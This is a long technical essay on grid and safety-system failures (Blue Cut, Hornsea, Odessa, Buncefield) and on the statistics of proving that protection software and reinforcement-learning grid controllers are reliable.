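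A cascade can also begin with a misoperation. In 2023, Brazil's north-east was exporting power close to its limit when a logic error in a protection scheme opened one healthy 500 kV line. Planners' studies indicated that the grid could withstand this, but wind and solar plants supported the voltage much less than modelled. About half a second later, a scheme designed to separate parts of the grid that fall out of step opened four more 500 kV lines. Load shedding eventually disconnected 31 percent of the country's load.

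NERC now gives each misoperation an impact score based on the voltage, the type of equipment, the cause and the kind of error. This is better than counting them all equally, but the score doesn't depend on how stressed the grid was at the time, so the logic error in Brazil would have scored the same on a quiet night.

Correct trips do not raise the misoperation rate, however much damage follows. On WECC's dashboard for the last quarter of 2025, which included the Wyoming blackout, the indicator for serious events was red and the one for misoperations was green.

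## Solar and wind inverters that behaved differently from their models

An inverter's software can stop a solar plant's output within milliseconds, without any separate relay operating. Since 2016, this software has repeatedly cut large amounts of generation after ordinary faults that relays had cleared correctly, and planners' models mostly did not predict these losses.

### A frequency that the grid never had

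On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire in southern California caused 15 faults on high-voltage lines. Solar plants cut their output after four of them, although the faults had not disconnected any of these plants from the grid. The largest loss was 1,178 MW, according to NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017).

About 700 MW of the loss came from inverters that calculated a frequency below 57 hertz. The real frequency never fell below 59.867 hertz.

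To stay in step with the grid, an inverter tracks the angle of the voltage wave, which advances by 360 degrees in each cycle. The control software that does this is called a phase-locked loop, and it calculates frequency from how fast the angle advances. A short circuit distorts the wave and can shift it suddenly, which the software may interpret as a change in frequency. The error is roughly:

**error (Hz) = shift (degrees) / (360 × measuring time in seconds)**

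For example, if the wave slips back by 20 degrees and the inverter measures over one cycle (0.0167 seconds), the error is 3.3 hertz, so a 60-hertz grid appears to be running at 56.7 hertz. The same shift measured over ten cycles would give an error of only 0.33 hertz.

The inverters tripped after 10 milliseconds below 57 hertz, less than one cycle. The fault lasted 0.04 seconds, and no large grid can slow to 57 hertz that quickly. By the inertia formula, an island with an inertia constant of 4 seconds that lost supply equal to its entire load would take 0.4 seconds to fall that far.

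The setting came partly from a misreading of NERC's standard for generator protection, which listed "instantaneous trip" at 57 hertz and below. Manufacturers thought inverters had to trip there, but the standard only allowed them to. Certification added to the problem because the US electrical code required solar developers to use inverters that had passed a test based on a standard for small generators on local networks. Those generators were supposed to disconnect quickly in a disturbance, so a large plant's inverters could pass by doing the same, although the transmission grid needed them to stay connected.

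Another 450 MW stopped through "momentary cessation", in which an inverter stays connected but supplies no current while the voltage is below 90 percent or above 110 percent of normal. These plants took about two minutes to return to full output. Roughly 100 MW more tripped on overcurrent for reasons the manufacturers had not yet found.

Manufacturers then replayed recordings of the fault into their inverters, and one model produced the false reading. Its maker agreed to add a five-second delay before the inverter trips on low frequency. Recordings of earlier faults could have been used for the same test before the plants entered service. Once the local utility and California's grid operator knew what to look for, they found more cases, and NERC lists eleven between August 2016 and May 2017.

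### An unstable controller at Hornsea

In Britain's outage of 9 August 2019, the Hornsea 1 wind farm failed because its own controllers made its voltage swing. Ørsted, the farm's Danish operator, described the sequence in a report that National Grid published.

When lightning lowered the grid voltage, the wind farm first supplied reactive power, as it should. It then swung between absorbing and supplying it, and on the last swing absorbed about 560 Mvar. The voltage in the cables between the turbines fell from 34 kV to about 20 kV. The turbines increased their current to maintain full power, which takes 1.7 times the current at 59 percent of the original voltage. Overcurrent protection shut down most of them, and output fell from 799 to 62 MW. The whole sequence took about 0.35 seconds.

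The wind farm had an electrical resonance, a natural rate of oscillation, at a frequency below 50 hertz, and its controls did not damp it enough. According to the *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019*, a transformer and an offshore circuit were out of service, which weakened the farm's internal network. On a weak network, a given change in reactive power shifts the voltage more, so each correction can create a larger error for the controller to correct next. The turbines still had the manufacturer's standard settings.

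Ørsted says it modelled and physically tested each stage of the wind farm as the grid code required. But the farm was unfinished and had only interim permission to export power. Testing the stages one at a time does not show how they behave together on a weakened internal network during a fault. Evidence about severe faults has to come largely from simulation, and Ofgem found that Ørsted had not told the grid operator about the problems its simulations showed at full output.

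Another warning came ten minutes before the lightning strike, when a 2 percent voltage change set off a smaller oscillation at Hornsea that died away. A field test could have safely made a change of that size without disconnecting the wind farm. It would have been useful for revealing the oscillation, because a larger disturbance could push the turbines to their current limits, where they shut down.

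Ørsted updated the software the next day. The manufacturer had already proposed the update to deal with the problem at full output, and Ørsted had planned to install it on 13 August. Ofgem criticised the grid operator for letting the wind farm reconnect before anyone had established the root cause.

### Odessa, twice

On 9 May 2021, a surge arrester failed at a gas-fired power station near Odessa, Texas. Relays cleared the fault within three cycles, or 0.05 seconds. The station lost 192 MW, but solar plants up to 200 miles away lost 1,112 MW. The breakdown below comes from NERC and Texas RE's *Odessa Disturbance* (2021). (Texas RE oversees grid reliability in the state.)

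| Cause | Solar output lost (MW) |
|---|---|
| Inverters' phase-locked loops lost synchronism | 389 |
| Inverters tripped on brief overvoltage | 269 |
| Momentary cessation, followed by slow recovery | 153 |
| Feeder relays tripped on brief overvoltage | 147 |
| Inverters tripped on a false low frequency | 48 |
| A feeder relay tripped on low frequency | 21 |
| Unknown or not analysed | 85 |

The first cause was a protective function in one manufacturer's inverters, which probably tripped them whenever the voltage angle shifted by about 10 degrees. The manufacturer said that other functions protected the equipment well enough. It was shipping new inverters with this function turned off, but removed it at existing plants only if the owner asked.

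Owners also could not identify anything that other trips had protected. One plant's feeder relays tripped at exactly the limit in NERC's standard, and its owner could not explain what the relays were for. The low-frequency relay had no delay, although its manufacturer recommended at least five cycles. Several owners replied that their plants had "operated as designed". NERC's misoperation rules did not require owners to analyse such trips, so NERC's published misoperation rates can omit these losses.

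The investigators also found that one manufacturer's inverters left their capacitors connected after tripping. Each inverter kept supplying about 0.8 Mvar of reactive power, so a plant with 50 of them supplied about 40 Mvar. Like the fixed power factor of Spanish plants in 2025, this left the plants unable to help control the voltage. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, had not known that the capacitors stayed connected.

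In June 2022, a second fault near Odessa cut solar output at 14 sites by 1,709 MW. ERCOT (2022) reported that nine of those sites had also lost output in 2021. NERC traced the largest losses to overcurrent protection, sudden shifts in voltage angle and brief overvoltage. A gas-fired plant near the Rio Grande Valley also tripped, losing about 309 MW.

### Why the usual simulation misses these failures

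Planners usually study faults with phasor-based simulation, also called positive-sequence simulation. It treats the voltage as a clean sine wave, balanced across the three phases, and describes it by a phasor, which is the wave's size and angle. The simulation updates the phasor about every quarter of a cycle, or 4 milliseconds. This is fast enough for generators, which take much longer to change speed.

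An electromagnetic transient (EMT) simulation calculates the instantaneous voltage and current on each phase, typically in steps of microseconds. It can therefore show spikes, distortion and differences between phases.

At Odessa, some inverters tripped when the voltage at any instant exceeded 130 percent of its normal peak. If a spike raised one peak of the wave by 30 percent for 2 milliseconds, an inverter set to trip at that level could disconnect. But the root-mean-square voltage, the average that engineers use, would rise by only about 8 percent over that cycle, so a phasor model would show a mild overvoltage and no trip. It would also miss the false frequency reading at Blue Cut, because it doesn't represent the distorted wave that caused it. Most phasor models leave out the phase-locked loop.

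NERC and Texas RE listed nine causes of tripping from the Odessa event and earlier ones. They judged that phasor simulation could accurately represent only one of them, a trip on a sudden shift in phase angle. Electromagnetic transient (EMT) simulation, in their judgment, could represent all but a feeder relay tripping on low frequency, because few EMT models of such relays existed. NERC corrected one entry in the list the following year.

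According to the 2021 list, phasor simulation could not have represented the causes of 874 MW (79 percent) of the solar loss at Odessa. That figure falls to 485 MW if the 389 MW in the table's first row is classed as an angle-shift trip, as the 10-degree setting suggests. Phasor simulation is still useful for studying momentary cessation, which depends on how far the voltage dips. After Blue Cut, engineers simulated such dips and estimated that a single fault could affect about 7,200 MW of inverters.

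EMT simulation helps only if the model contains the functions that trip the real plant. ERCOT had EMT models for 15 of the 18 solar plants it reviewed after the 2021 disturbance. Its standard tests on the phasor and EMT models it held did not reproduce the trips that had occurred at several plants, apparently because the models lacked some protection settings and built-in responses. NERC and Texas RE argue that EMT studies before connection should have caught all these problems. That is true of studies with complete models, but several faulty plants would have passed studies that used the models ERCOT had been given.

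### From advice to rules

NERC at first relied on advice, issuing alerts after the California disturbances and publishing guidelines in 2018 and 2019. By 2021, most of the plant owners involved in the Odessa disturbance knew about the guidelines but were not following them. The binding standard was also weak, because auditors checked documents showing a plant's protection settings, not whether the plant stayed connected during a real fault.

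Texas began checking the quality of new plants' phasor models in May 2020. In March 2021 it added tests of EMT models, comparisons between the two kinds of model, and checks of the models against the settings in the field. These rules did not apply to existing plants.

The next step was to require "ride-through", which means that a plant keeps operating through a disturbance of a given size. ERCOT (2022) proposed that inverters should withstand a 45-degree shift in voltage angle, compared with 25 degrees in IEEE 2800, an industry standard for inverters on transmission grids. Texas adopted ride-through rules in 2024, after a long dispute over how much owners of older plants should have to change.

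FERC's *Reliability Standards to Address Inverter-Based Resources* (2022) proposed that NERC write standards on data sharing, model validation, planning studies and performance. FERC ordered NERC to do so in October 2023. Three of the resulting standards directly address the failures at Odessa. PRC-028 requires recording equipment at plants, PRC-029 requires plants to ride through disturbances, and PRC-030 requires owners to investigate unexpected losses of output. FERC approved the ride-through standard in July 2025, and it took effect in October 2026, with exemptions for older plants whose hardware cannot comply.

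The recording rule may matter as much as the ride-through rule. After the 2021 disturbance, only one plant could supply detailed recordings from individual inverters that had tripped. Measurements at the point where a plant connects to the grid can look normal even when the voltage at an inverter is abnormal.

The failures continued while regulators were writing these standards. NERC and WECC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* describes four disturbances between March and June 2024, including losses of 1,046, 698 and 532 MW. Relays cleared the initial fault normally in every case.

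In Britain, Ofgem told the grid operator to improve its compliance tests and its modelling of complex plants. The change log in NESO's *STCP19-5 Offshore Transmission Compliance Process & Compliance Testing* (2023) records an update that year to match technical changes in the grid code.

### Data centres

Large customers can also disconnect in response to a fault, which makes the frequency rise instead of fall. In July 2024, repeated faults on a 230 kV line in Northern Virginia led data centres to drop about 1,500 MW of load. NERC found that backup power systems had counted the voltage dips and, after three within a minute, moved the computers to backup supply, where they stayed until staff reconnected them by hand. A simulation of a single fault would not have shown this loss of load.

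In May 2026 NERC issued a Level 3 alert about data-centre loads, a year after it issued one about inverters. Level 3 is its highest level, reserved for actions it considers essential, and recipients have to report back. The testing problem is much the same in both cases, because planners need to know settings inside equipment that grid companies do not own. The problem may be harder to solve for data centres, since NERC's standards have mainly applied to generators and grid companies, not their customers.

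### Whether detailed models are worth the delay

The main objections to electromagnetic transient (EMT) studies are that they are slow and expensive. Texas had about 25,000 MW of solar plants with signed connection agreements in 2021, and NERC and Texas RE acknowledge that connecting plants quickly often conflicts with studying them thoroughly. ERCOT did not have time to finish checking its models of the affected plants before NERC and Texas RE published their report.

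Older plants are harder to fix. After Blue Cut, one manufacturer said that 40 percent of its installed inverters would need major modification or replacement to stop momentary cessation at low voltage. Some manufacturers had gone out of business, and others had dismantled the laboratories where they certified their inverters. With a better model of such a plant, planners would at least know how much generation they might lose, although the model would not fix the plant.

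The cost of testing is easier to justify for new plants, because many use the same inverters. Equipment from a single manufacturer accounted for 63 percent of the solar output lost at Odessa in 2021. A manufacturer can test one inverter model against recorded faults and use the results for every plant that uses it, although engineers still need to check each plant's settings and controller. Planners can limit regional electromagnetic transient (EMT) studies to areas with many inverters or a weak grid.

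Plant owners can check their models more cheaply against recordings from ordinary faults, since lightning, fires and failed equipment test inverters many times a year. If owners had done this after each fault, they could have found many of these errors while the losses were still small. The owners of the nine Texas sites that failed in both 2021 and 2022 had a year to investigate after the first failure.

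## Reactor and plant shutdown systems: how many tests support a safety claim

Ordinary grid faults test inverters many times a year, but the shutdown system of a reactor or chemical plant may go years without having to act. Its owner still has to show a regulator beforehand how likely it is to work. Engineers express this as the probability of failure on demand, where a "demand" is any time the system has to act. For parts that wear out, they estimate it from failure rates and the time between tests. For software, they can estimate it from the number of simulated emergencies the software has handled without an error.

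### Safety integrity levels and proof tests

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels. The ranges below come from *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the report of an official British study group.

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Fails less than once in |
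|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 demands |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 demands |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 demands |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 demands |

Shutdown systems can have hidden failures, as relays do. A valve that has stuck open, for example, looks normal until somebody tries to close it. Engineers call this kind of failure dangerous and undetected, and they look for it with periodic proof tests. For a single device, the usual approximation is:

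**average probability of failure on demand = (dangerous undetected failure rate × proof-test interval) / 2**

The formula divides by 2 because a fault that appears at a random moment between two tests stays hidden, on average, for half the interval.

Suppose a valve has 2 dangerous undetected failures per million hours. Testing it every year (8,760 hours) gives 0.000002 × 8,760 / 2 = 0.0088, which is within level 2. Testing it every three years gives 0.026, which is only within level 1.

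The formula assumes that the test finds every fault. If the yearly test misses one fault in ten, and those faults remain until the owner replaces the valve after ten years, the average rises to 0.017 and the valve drops to level 1. The formula also assumes that the test does no harm.

Software needs a different calculation because it does not wear out. A design fault is present from the first day, and the program fails whenever it receives inputs that trigger it. Littlewood and colleagues explain that engineers still need probabilities because they do not know which inputs trigger a fault or which inputs the next emergency will produce.

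### Counting failure-free tests

If a system fails on a fraction p of demands, its chance of passing n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 99 percent confidence that the system is better than some value of p, engineers need enough tests that a system exactly that bad would have only a 1 percent chance of passing them all. Solving for n gives:

**n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − p)**

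For one failure in a thousand demands, this is ln(0.01) / ln(0.999), or about 4,600 tests. The table gives the running time at five minutes per test, roughly how long each test took on the equipment built for the Sizewell B reactor.

| Claim: fails less than once in | Tests for 95% confidence | Tests for 99% confidence | Running time for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 demands | 29 | 44 | 4 hours |
| 100 demands | 299 | 459 | 1.6 days |
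| 1,000 demands | 2,995 | 4,603 | 16 days |
| 10,000 demands | 29,956 | 46,050 | 160 days |
| 100,000 demands | 299,572 | 460,515 | 4.4 years |

Raising the confidence from 95 to 99 percent takes about 50 percent more tests, but showing that the failure probability is ten times lower takes ten times as many.

Real emergencies are too rare to supply these numbers. Ten successes in ten real demands show, at 99 percent confidence, only that a shutdown system fails on fewer than 37 demands in 100.

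### What the count assumes

The test demands must resemble real ones in kind and in how often each kind occurs. Suppose 1 percent of real demands are of a kind that the testers left out, and the system fails on half of those. It then fails on 0.5 percent of all demands, which is five times the limit if the claim is at most one failure per thousand demands, however many tests it has passed. The study group cites the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, whose software had worked on Ariane 4 but failed under launch conditions that its designers had not planned for.

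The system must also stay the same. Any change to the software may introduce a new fault, so engineers cannot simply carry over the earlier test count. Littlewood and colleagues report that changes to the protection software at Canada's Darlington nuclear plant became impossible to approve after commissioning, because nobody could show that the software would remain as reliable. A frequently updated AI agent would raise the same difficulty.

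Kuball (2024), in slides for the power company EDF Energy, adds that tests must not influence each other's results and that testers must detect every failure. The testers therefore need a trustworthy way to work out the right response to each simulated emergency, since a mistake there could hide failures.

### The protection system at Sizewell B

Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor in Suffolk, has a computer-based primary protection system and a separate secondary system of hard-wired circuits that use no software. A minister told the UK Parliament in 1989 that the primary system was to protect against all faults and the secondary against "the less unlikely" ones (Hansard, 1989).

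The primary system has four channels, and two must agree before it acts. Like redundant relays, this arrangement tolerates a failed component but not a design error, because all four channels run the same software.

In its safety case, the evidence submitted to the regulator, Sizewell's operator claimed that the primary system would fail on no more than one demand in 1,000 and the hard-wired system on no more than one in 10,000. In 1991 Britain's Nuclear Installations Inspectorate had judged one in 10,000 to be the best that anyone could justifiably claim for software, so the claim for the primary system allowed ten times as many failures as this limit.

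The operator, Nuclear Electric, could not support even that claim with numbers alone. The inspectorate wanted several kinds of evidence, including proof of good development practice, independent checks and tests of the finished system. Analysts examined the program without running it, a technique Ward (1993) describes in *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell ‘B’ Primary Protection System*. For the tests, engineers planned to use a rig from Rolls-Royce and Associates to feed changing plant signals into a representative set of the real equipment, according to Tooley and Stokes (1992), in *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]*.

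The Independent reported that the British Computer Society considered the software too long and complex to be completely reliable. In an open letter, the society suggested upgrading the hard-wired system. According to an answer in Hansard (1993), the inspectorate saw no safety issues in the letter beyond those already receiving attention.

The assessors, including the regulator, eventually agreed that the software met its target of one failure in 1,000. Critics wanted more confidence in that claim, not a stronger claim. They called for further tests, drawn at random from a realistic mix of emergencies, so that engineers could apply the formula for failure-free tests. The study group found no agreed principle for deciding whether the extra confidence was necessary.

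The critics had the better argument. At five minutes each, 4,603 tests would have taken 16 days of running time, which is short compared with the years spent on the safety case. Building a simulator with a realistic mix of emergencies and checking every result would have been harder. The inspectorate did not yet consider such testing proven enough to settle a numerical claim, but the tests might still have revealed a fault that the analysts had missed.

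The study group recommended that safety cases for reactor protection include a measurement of software reliability. Littlewood, its chairman, already advocated statistical methods, but the group also included Tooley of Nuclear Electric, who had co-written the paper on Sizewell's tests. British practice has since moved somewhat in this direction. The current nuclear regulator, ONR, lists statistical testing among the independent checks planned for the protection system of a later reactor design, the UK EPR.

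### What a separate backup adds

Having two protection systems at Sizewell B makes modest reliability claims more acceptable. Suppose a common fault occurs once a year, and the chance of failing to respond is 1/1,000 for the primary system and 1/10,000 for the secondary. If the systems fail independently, the chance that neither works is 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, so the fault should go unprotected about once in 10 million years. The same is true of a rare fault that occurs once in 10,000 years and is covered only by the primary system.

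The figure for the common fault depends heavily on the two systems failing independently. If some shared weakness, such as a wrong assumption about the reactor, makes both fail on one demand in 100,000, the fault occurs without protection about once in 100,000 years instead of once in 10 million. Littlewood and colleagues therefore reject calculations that treat two software systems as independent. They have more confidence in a very simple backup, possibly hard-wired, because engineers can understand it well enough to rule out some kinds of design fault.

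### Why testing cannot support very high claims

Other industries set much stricter targets. A common requirement for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this target is not unreasonable, because even if a critical system meets it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

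Their argument uses Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief and updates it as evidence arrives. For an observer with no earlier knowledge, they derive:

**chance of another t hours without failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)**

Here t₀ is the number of failure-free hours so far. After 1,000 such hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50 percent, and the chance of another million is about 0.1 percent. For an even chance of another billion hours without failure, the observer would first need to see a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years.

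Finding and fixing faults during testing is not enough to support a safety claim. In one command-and-control system, testers increased the total running time almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, leaving those that rarely cause one. In a study of some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

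Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reach the same conclusion with classical statistics. They consider a system whose chance of failing during a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. They also fit a trend to the failure rates of six programs as programmers removed bugs. If the trend continued, finding just the last bug that had to be removed to reach the required reliability would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

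A shutdown system is easier to test than a flight controller because testers only need to simulate demands, the occasions when the plant needs to shut down. If a plant has one demand a year, a failure rate of one in 1,000 demands means one failure in 1,000 years. Testers would need 4,600 years to show this by running the plant, but they can simulate the 4,603 demands in 16 days. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that systems with few inputs can be exceptions to their conclusion if each test is fast, though they warn that slower systems usually take longer to test per input.

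Like Littlewood and Strigini, they do not argue that very reliable software cannot exist. Some aircraft software has run for years in hundreds of planes without failing, but regulators did not have that record when they had to decide whether the planes could fly.

### Replies from diversity, proof and prior evidence

One approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, at least two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Testers could then measure the reliability of each version and calculate the reliability of the combined system.

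In practice, the versions do not fail independently. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. One reason is that some inputs are hard for every programmer to handle. Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard, and each of two versions fails independently on a tenth of these and on nothing else. Each version fails on one input in 1,000, but both fail together on one in 10,000, rather than the one in a million expected if failures were independent across all inputs. The second version therefore reduces failures by a factor of ten, which matches the study group's rule of thumb for software diversity.

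Testers also cannot show that a particular set of versions is independent enough. If two versions fail together about once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will probably not reveal a shared failure.

Mathematical proof covers every input, so it avoids the problem of counting tests. It can show that a program matches its specification, but the specification may be wrong. A proof that the load-shedding relays met their specification would not have prevented the blackout in Spain in April 2025. A proof can also contain errors. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought proofs might eventually give nearly complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of no example yet.

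Prior evidence, such as a developer's good record, gives only limited support to a safety claim. If all ten of a developer's earlier products met their targets and nothing else is known, the formula that Littlewood and Strigini use gives the next product an 11 in 12 chance of meeting its target. The remaining doubt, about 8 percent, is far too large for a claim of one failure in a billion. Adding a long failure-free test raises confidence, but not enough to justify that claim.

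Expert judgement has a similar limit. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) examines how to use an expert's claim about a system when the expert is not certain of it. Suppose an expert is 99 percent sure that a system fails less than once in 10,000 demands. If the system might fail on every demand when the expert is wrong, a cautious regulator can assume only that it fails on about one demand in 100, and almost all of that figure comes from the expert's 1 percent doubt.

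These replies are more useful for the modest claims made for shutdown systems than for claims of one failure in a billion hours, which they do not justify. This is because testing can supply much of the evidence for a modest reliability figure, and other evidence can cover some of what testing misses. Analysts may find a fault triggered by an input that the testers left out, and a hard-wired backup may work when the software's designers have misunderstood the plant. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least some cases, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

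According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing when engineers validate a system at safety integrity level 4, but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. Including software in a plant's overall risk calculation also remains difficult, and research for ONR found a lack of guidance on how to produce realistic failure figures.

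### Buncefield: a switch disabled after its test

On 11 December 2005, petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London, and exploded. More than 40 people were injured and the fire burned for five days. A high-level switch should have stopped the filling automatically. *Buncefield*, a report by the Competent Authority (the safety and environmental regulators), explains that technicians had tested the switch periodically but it was disabled that night.

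The switch hung near the top of Tank 912. If the tank became too full, its floating lid would lift a weight, which moved a magnet and triggered the shutdown. A lever on the outside let technicians check the switch without overfilling the tank:

| Lever position | Effect |
|---|---|
| Raised | Triggers the alarm circuit, as a full tank would |
| Horizontal | Normal operation |
| Lowered | Disables the switch when it is guarding against a high level |

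The lever had a lowered position only because the manufacturer, TAV Engineering, also sold the switch for detecting low levels. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal after each test. Motherwell Control Systems, the contractor that installed the switch, apparently thought the padlock was meant to prevent tampering and did not fit it. The lever could therefore stay in the lowered position after a test, or fall into it.

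The test showed that the alarm circuit worked while the lever was raised, but not that the switch would work after the technician had left. A checklist ending with "lever horizontal, padlock on" would have covered this.

If testing can harm the device, the proof-test formula needs another term. The valve tested yearly has a probability of failure of 0.0088. If one test in 50 leaves it disabled until the next test, that probability rises by 0.02, and the valve drops from level 2 to level 1. Monthly tests would reduce the original 0.0088 to 0.0007 but would not reduce the added 0.02.

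The depot's other safeguards offered little protection. The tank had three high-level alarms, but all relied on the same gauge, which stuck at 03:05 while petrol kept flowing in. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. An emergency stop button on the control-room screen had never been connected. Staff had also kept tanks in use without a working high-level switch, in one case for at least nine months. Nine months without protection in ten years would by itself give a probability of failure of 0.075, which is level 1 at best.

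There were signs that the maintenance tests were misleading. According to a summary by the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), the switch passed the tests, but operating staff said it didn't work. HSE's *Buncefield response* reports that five companies were convicted and had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs. TAV later added a pin that stops the lever from dropping below the horizontal, so the switch no longer depends on a technician remembering the padlock.

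## Reinforcement learning for grid emergencies and the search for test scenarios

Unlike the Sizewell B software, controllers produced by reinforcement learning have no written rules for analysts to read. A program tries actions in a simulated grid, receives a numerical reward for each result, and gradually adjusts itself to earn more total reward. The finished controller is usually a neural network, a large formula with many adjustable numbers that turns measurements into actions.

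Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adaptive Power System Emergency Control using Deep Reinforcement Learning* that most emergency controls have fixed settings, which engineers work out in advance from a few typical or worst-case conditions. The appeal of reinforcement learning is that a trained network could choose how much load to shed, and where, to suit the state of the grid at that moment. Testers then have to find out what the network does in conditions for which nobody wrote a rule.

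### Why training undervalues emergencies

Grid records contain little about emergencies. Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021), in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, list this among the main obstacles to using machine learning on grids. They write that almost all the data come from normal operation and that models of protection schemes are especially hard to get. Developers therefore train controllers in simulation, where they can create as many emergencies as they like but have to decide which ones to create and how often.

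Simulated emergencies hardly affect training if they are as rare as real ones, because the usual algorithms maximise expected reward, an average over all the situations in training. Suppose an emergency occurs on one simulated day in 10,000. Controller A earns 100 points on a normal day and loses 1,000 in an emergency, while controller B earns 99 points on a normal day and loses nothing in an emergency. Training would favour A, which averages about 99.9 points a day, compared with 99.0 for B.

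**A: (0.9999 × 100) − (0.0001 × 1,000) = 99.89**

**B: 0.9999 × 99 = 98.99**

Training favours A, which fails in every emergency, because it earns one more point on each normal day. The loss in an emergency would have to be about 10,000 points for B to score higher on average. Even a huge penalty has no effect if no emergency occurs during training, and a run of 10,000 days has a 37 percent chance of containing none.

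Developers can make emergencies more common in training or penalise failures more heavily, but both methods work only for emergencies the developers have thought of. A controller trained on faults that lower the voltage may have no useful response to the rising voltage that blacked out Spain.

### Too many combinations to try

Testers face the same problem of choice. Take a grid with 3,000 lines, transformers and generators, and suppose that one simulation takes a second.

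| Elements lost together | Combinations | Time on one computer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 50 minutes |
| 2 | 4.5 million | 52 days |
| 3 | 4.5 billion | 142 years |

There are about 4.5 million pairs (3,000 × 2,999 / 2) and about 4.5 billion triples (3,000 × 2,999 × 2,998 / 6). A thousand computers could finish all the triples in 52 days, but only for one state of the grid. The outcome also depends on how much power is flowing and on the order and timing of the failures.

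The list of elements may be incomplete. Cassiadoro and colleagues describe a European disturbance in which a busbar coupler, a switch inside a substation, opened and divided the substation in two. Several lines overloaded, and the grid split into two islands within 20 seconds. Many operating studies represent a substation as a single point, so they leave out this kind of failure even when they test the loss of each element on their list.

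### Searching for the dangerous combinations

A method called random chemistry tests many combinations at once. Engineers simulate disconnecting a large random set of elements, say 64, and try new sets until one causes a blackout. They then simulate disconnecting only a random half of that set. If the half still causes a blackout, they keep it and halve it again. If not, they try a different half. When only a few elements remain, they reconnect them one at a time and drop any element from the set if the blackout still happens without its disconnection.

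One simulation of a set of 64 elements covers all 41,664 triples in it. If a single triple causes the blackout, a random half of the set contains that triple about one time in eight to ten, so narrowing the set from 64 elements to 8 takes about 27 simulations. The final pruning takes 8 more.

The shortcut assumes that an extra outage never prevents a blackout, which is not always true. In *Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2025) trained a controller to stop cascades by disconnecting lines on purpose. They tested it on simulated grids with 14 and 118 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. In a smaller example, two lines fail and start a cascade, and opening a third line stops it. A random chemistry search could miss that dangerous pair if the larger sets of outages it tested also included the third line.

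Random chemistry finds dangerous combinations but does not estimate how likely they are. The simplest way to estimate a probability is to simulate random days and count the failures. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Technology in Power System Applications*, note that this typically takes hundreds of thousands or millions of runs, which is impractical when each run is a slow dynamic simulation.

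Importance sampling reduces the number of runs. Testers make failures more common in the simulation than in reality, then correct for this by giving each run a weight:

**weight = real probability of the run's failures / probability used in the test**

Suppose a blackout happens only when two particular lines fail together, and each fails independently with a probability of 0.001. The chance of a blackout is then one in a million, and ordinary sampling would need about 100 million runs to estimate it to within roughly 10 percent. If testers raise each line's failure probability to 0.5, both lines fail in about a quarter of the runs. To correct for the raised probabilities, testers give each of those runs a weight of 0.001² / 0.5², or 0.000004, and count the other runs as zero. The expected average over all runs is one in a million, the correct probability. This method needs only about 300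 runs to reach the same precision.

The testers have to know which probabilities to raise. If the failure of a third line could also cause a blackout, and they left its probability at 0.001, there would be a 74 percent chance that none of the 300 runs included it. Their estimate would then be far too low, and they could not tell this from the results.

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to look for failures in another controller. Testers define a failure, such as frequency below 58 hertz, and list the disturbances that the simulator can apply at each step, with a probability for each. A learning program chooses the disturbances while the controller under test responds. The program earns reward when the controller fails or comes close to failing, and loses reward for choosing unlikely disturbances. Over many runs, it moves towards the most probable sequences that lead to failure.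 For example, if both sequences caused a failure, it would earn more reward for two events with probabilities of 1/100 and 1/1,000 (one in 100,000 together) than for three events with probabilities of 1/100 each (one in a million together).

Engineers have used this method on collision-avoidance software for aircraft. It suits controllers whose actions affect what happens next, because the disturbances can respond to those actions. But some of the failures it finds may come from flaws in the simulator, and a search that finds no failures may have missed some.

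### Learned load shedding

Much of the early research on learned emergency control dealt with under-voltage load shedding, in which relays cut off customers when the local voltage stays low. A short circuit can stall air-conditioner motors, which then draw a large current that keeps the voltage low even after relays have cleared the fault. An ordinary relay sheds a fixed block of load after a fixed delay.

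Huang and colleagues, from the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), Google and Duke University, trained controllers for this task and for dynamic braking, which briefly absorbs surplus energy from generators that are speeding up. They used two small test grids, one with four generators and one with 39 buses. The reward combined the cost of each action with penalties for breaking the grid's limits. The team varied the faults and the grid model, added noise to the measurements, and reported excellent performance throughout.

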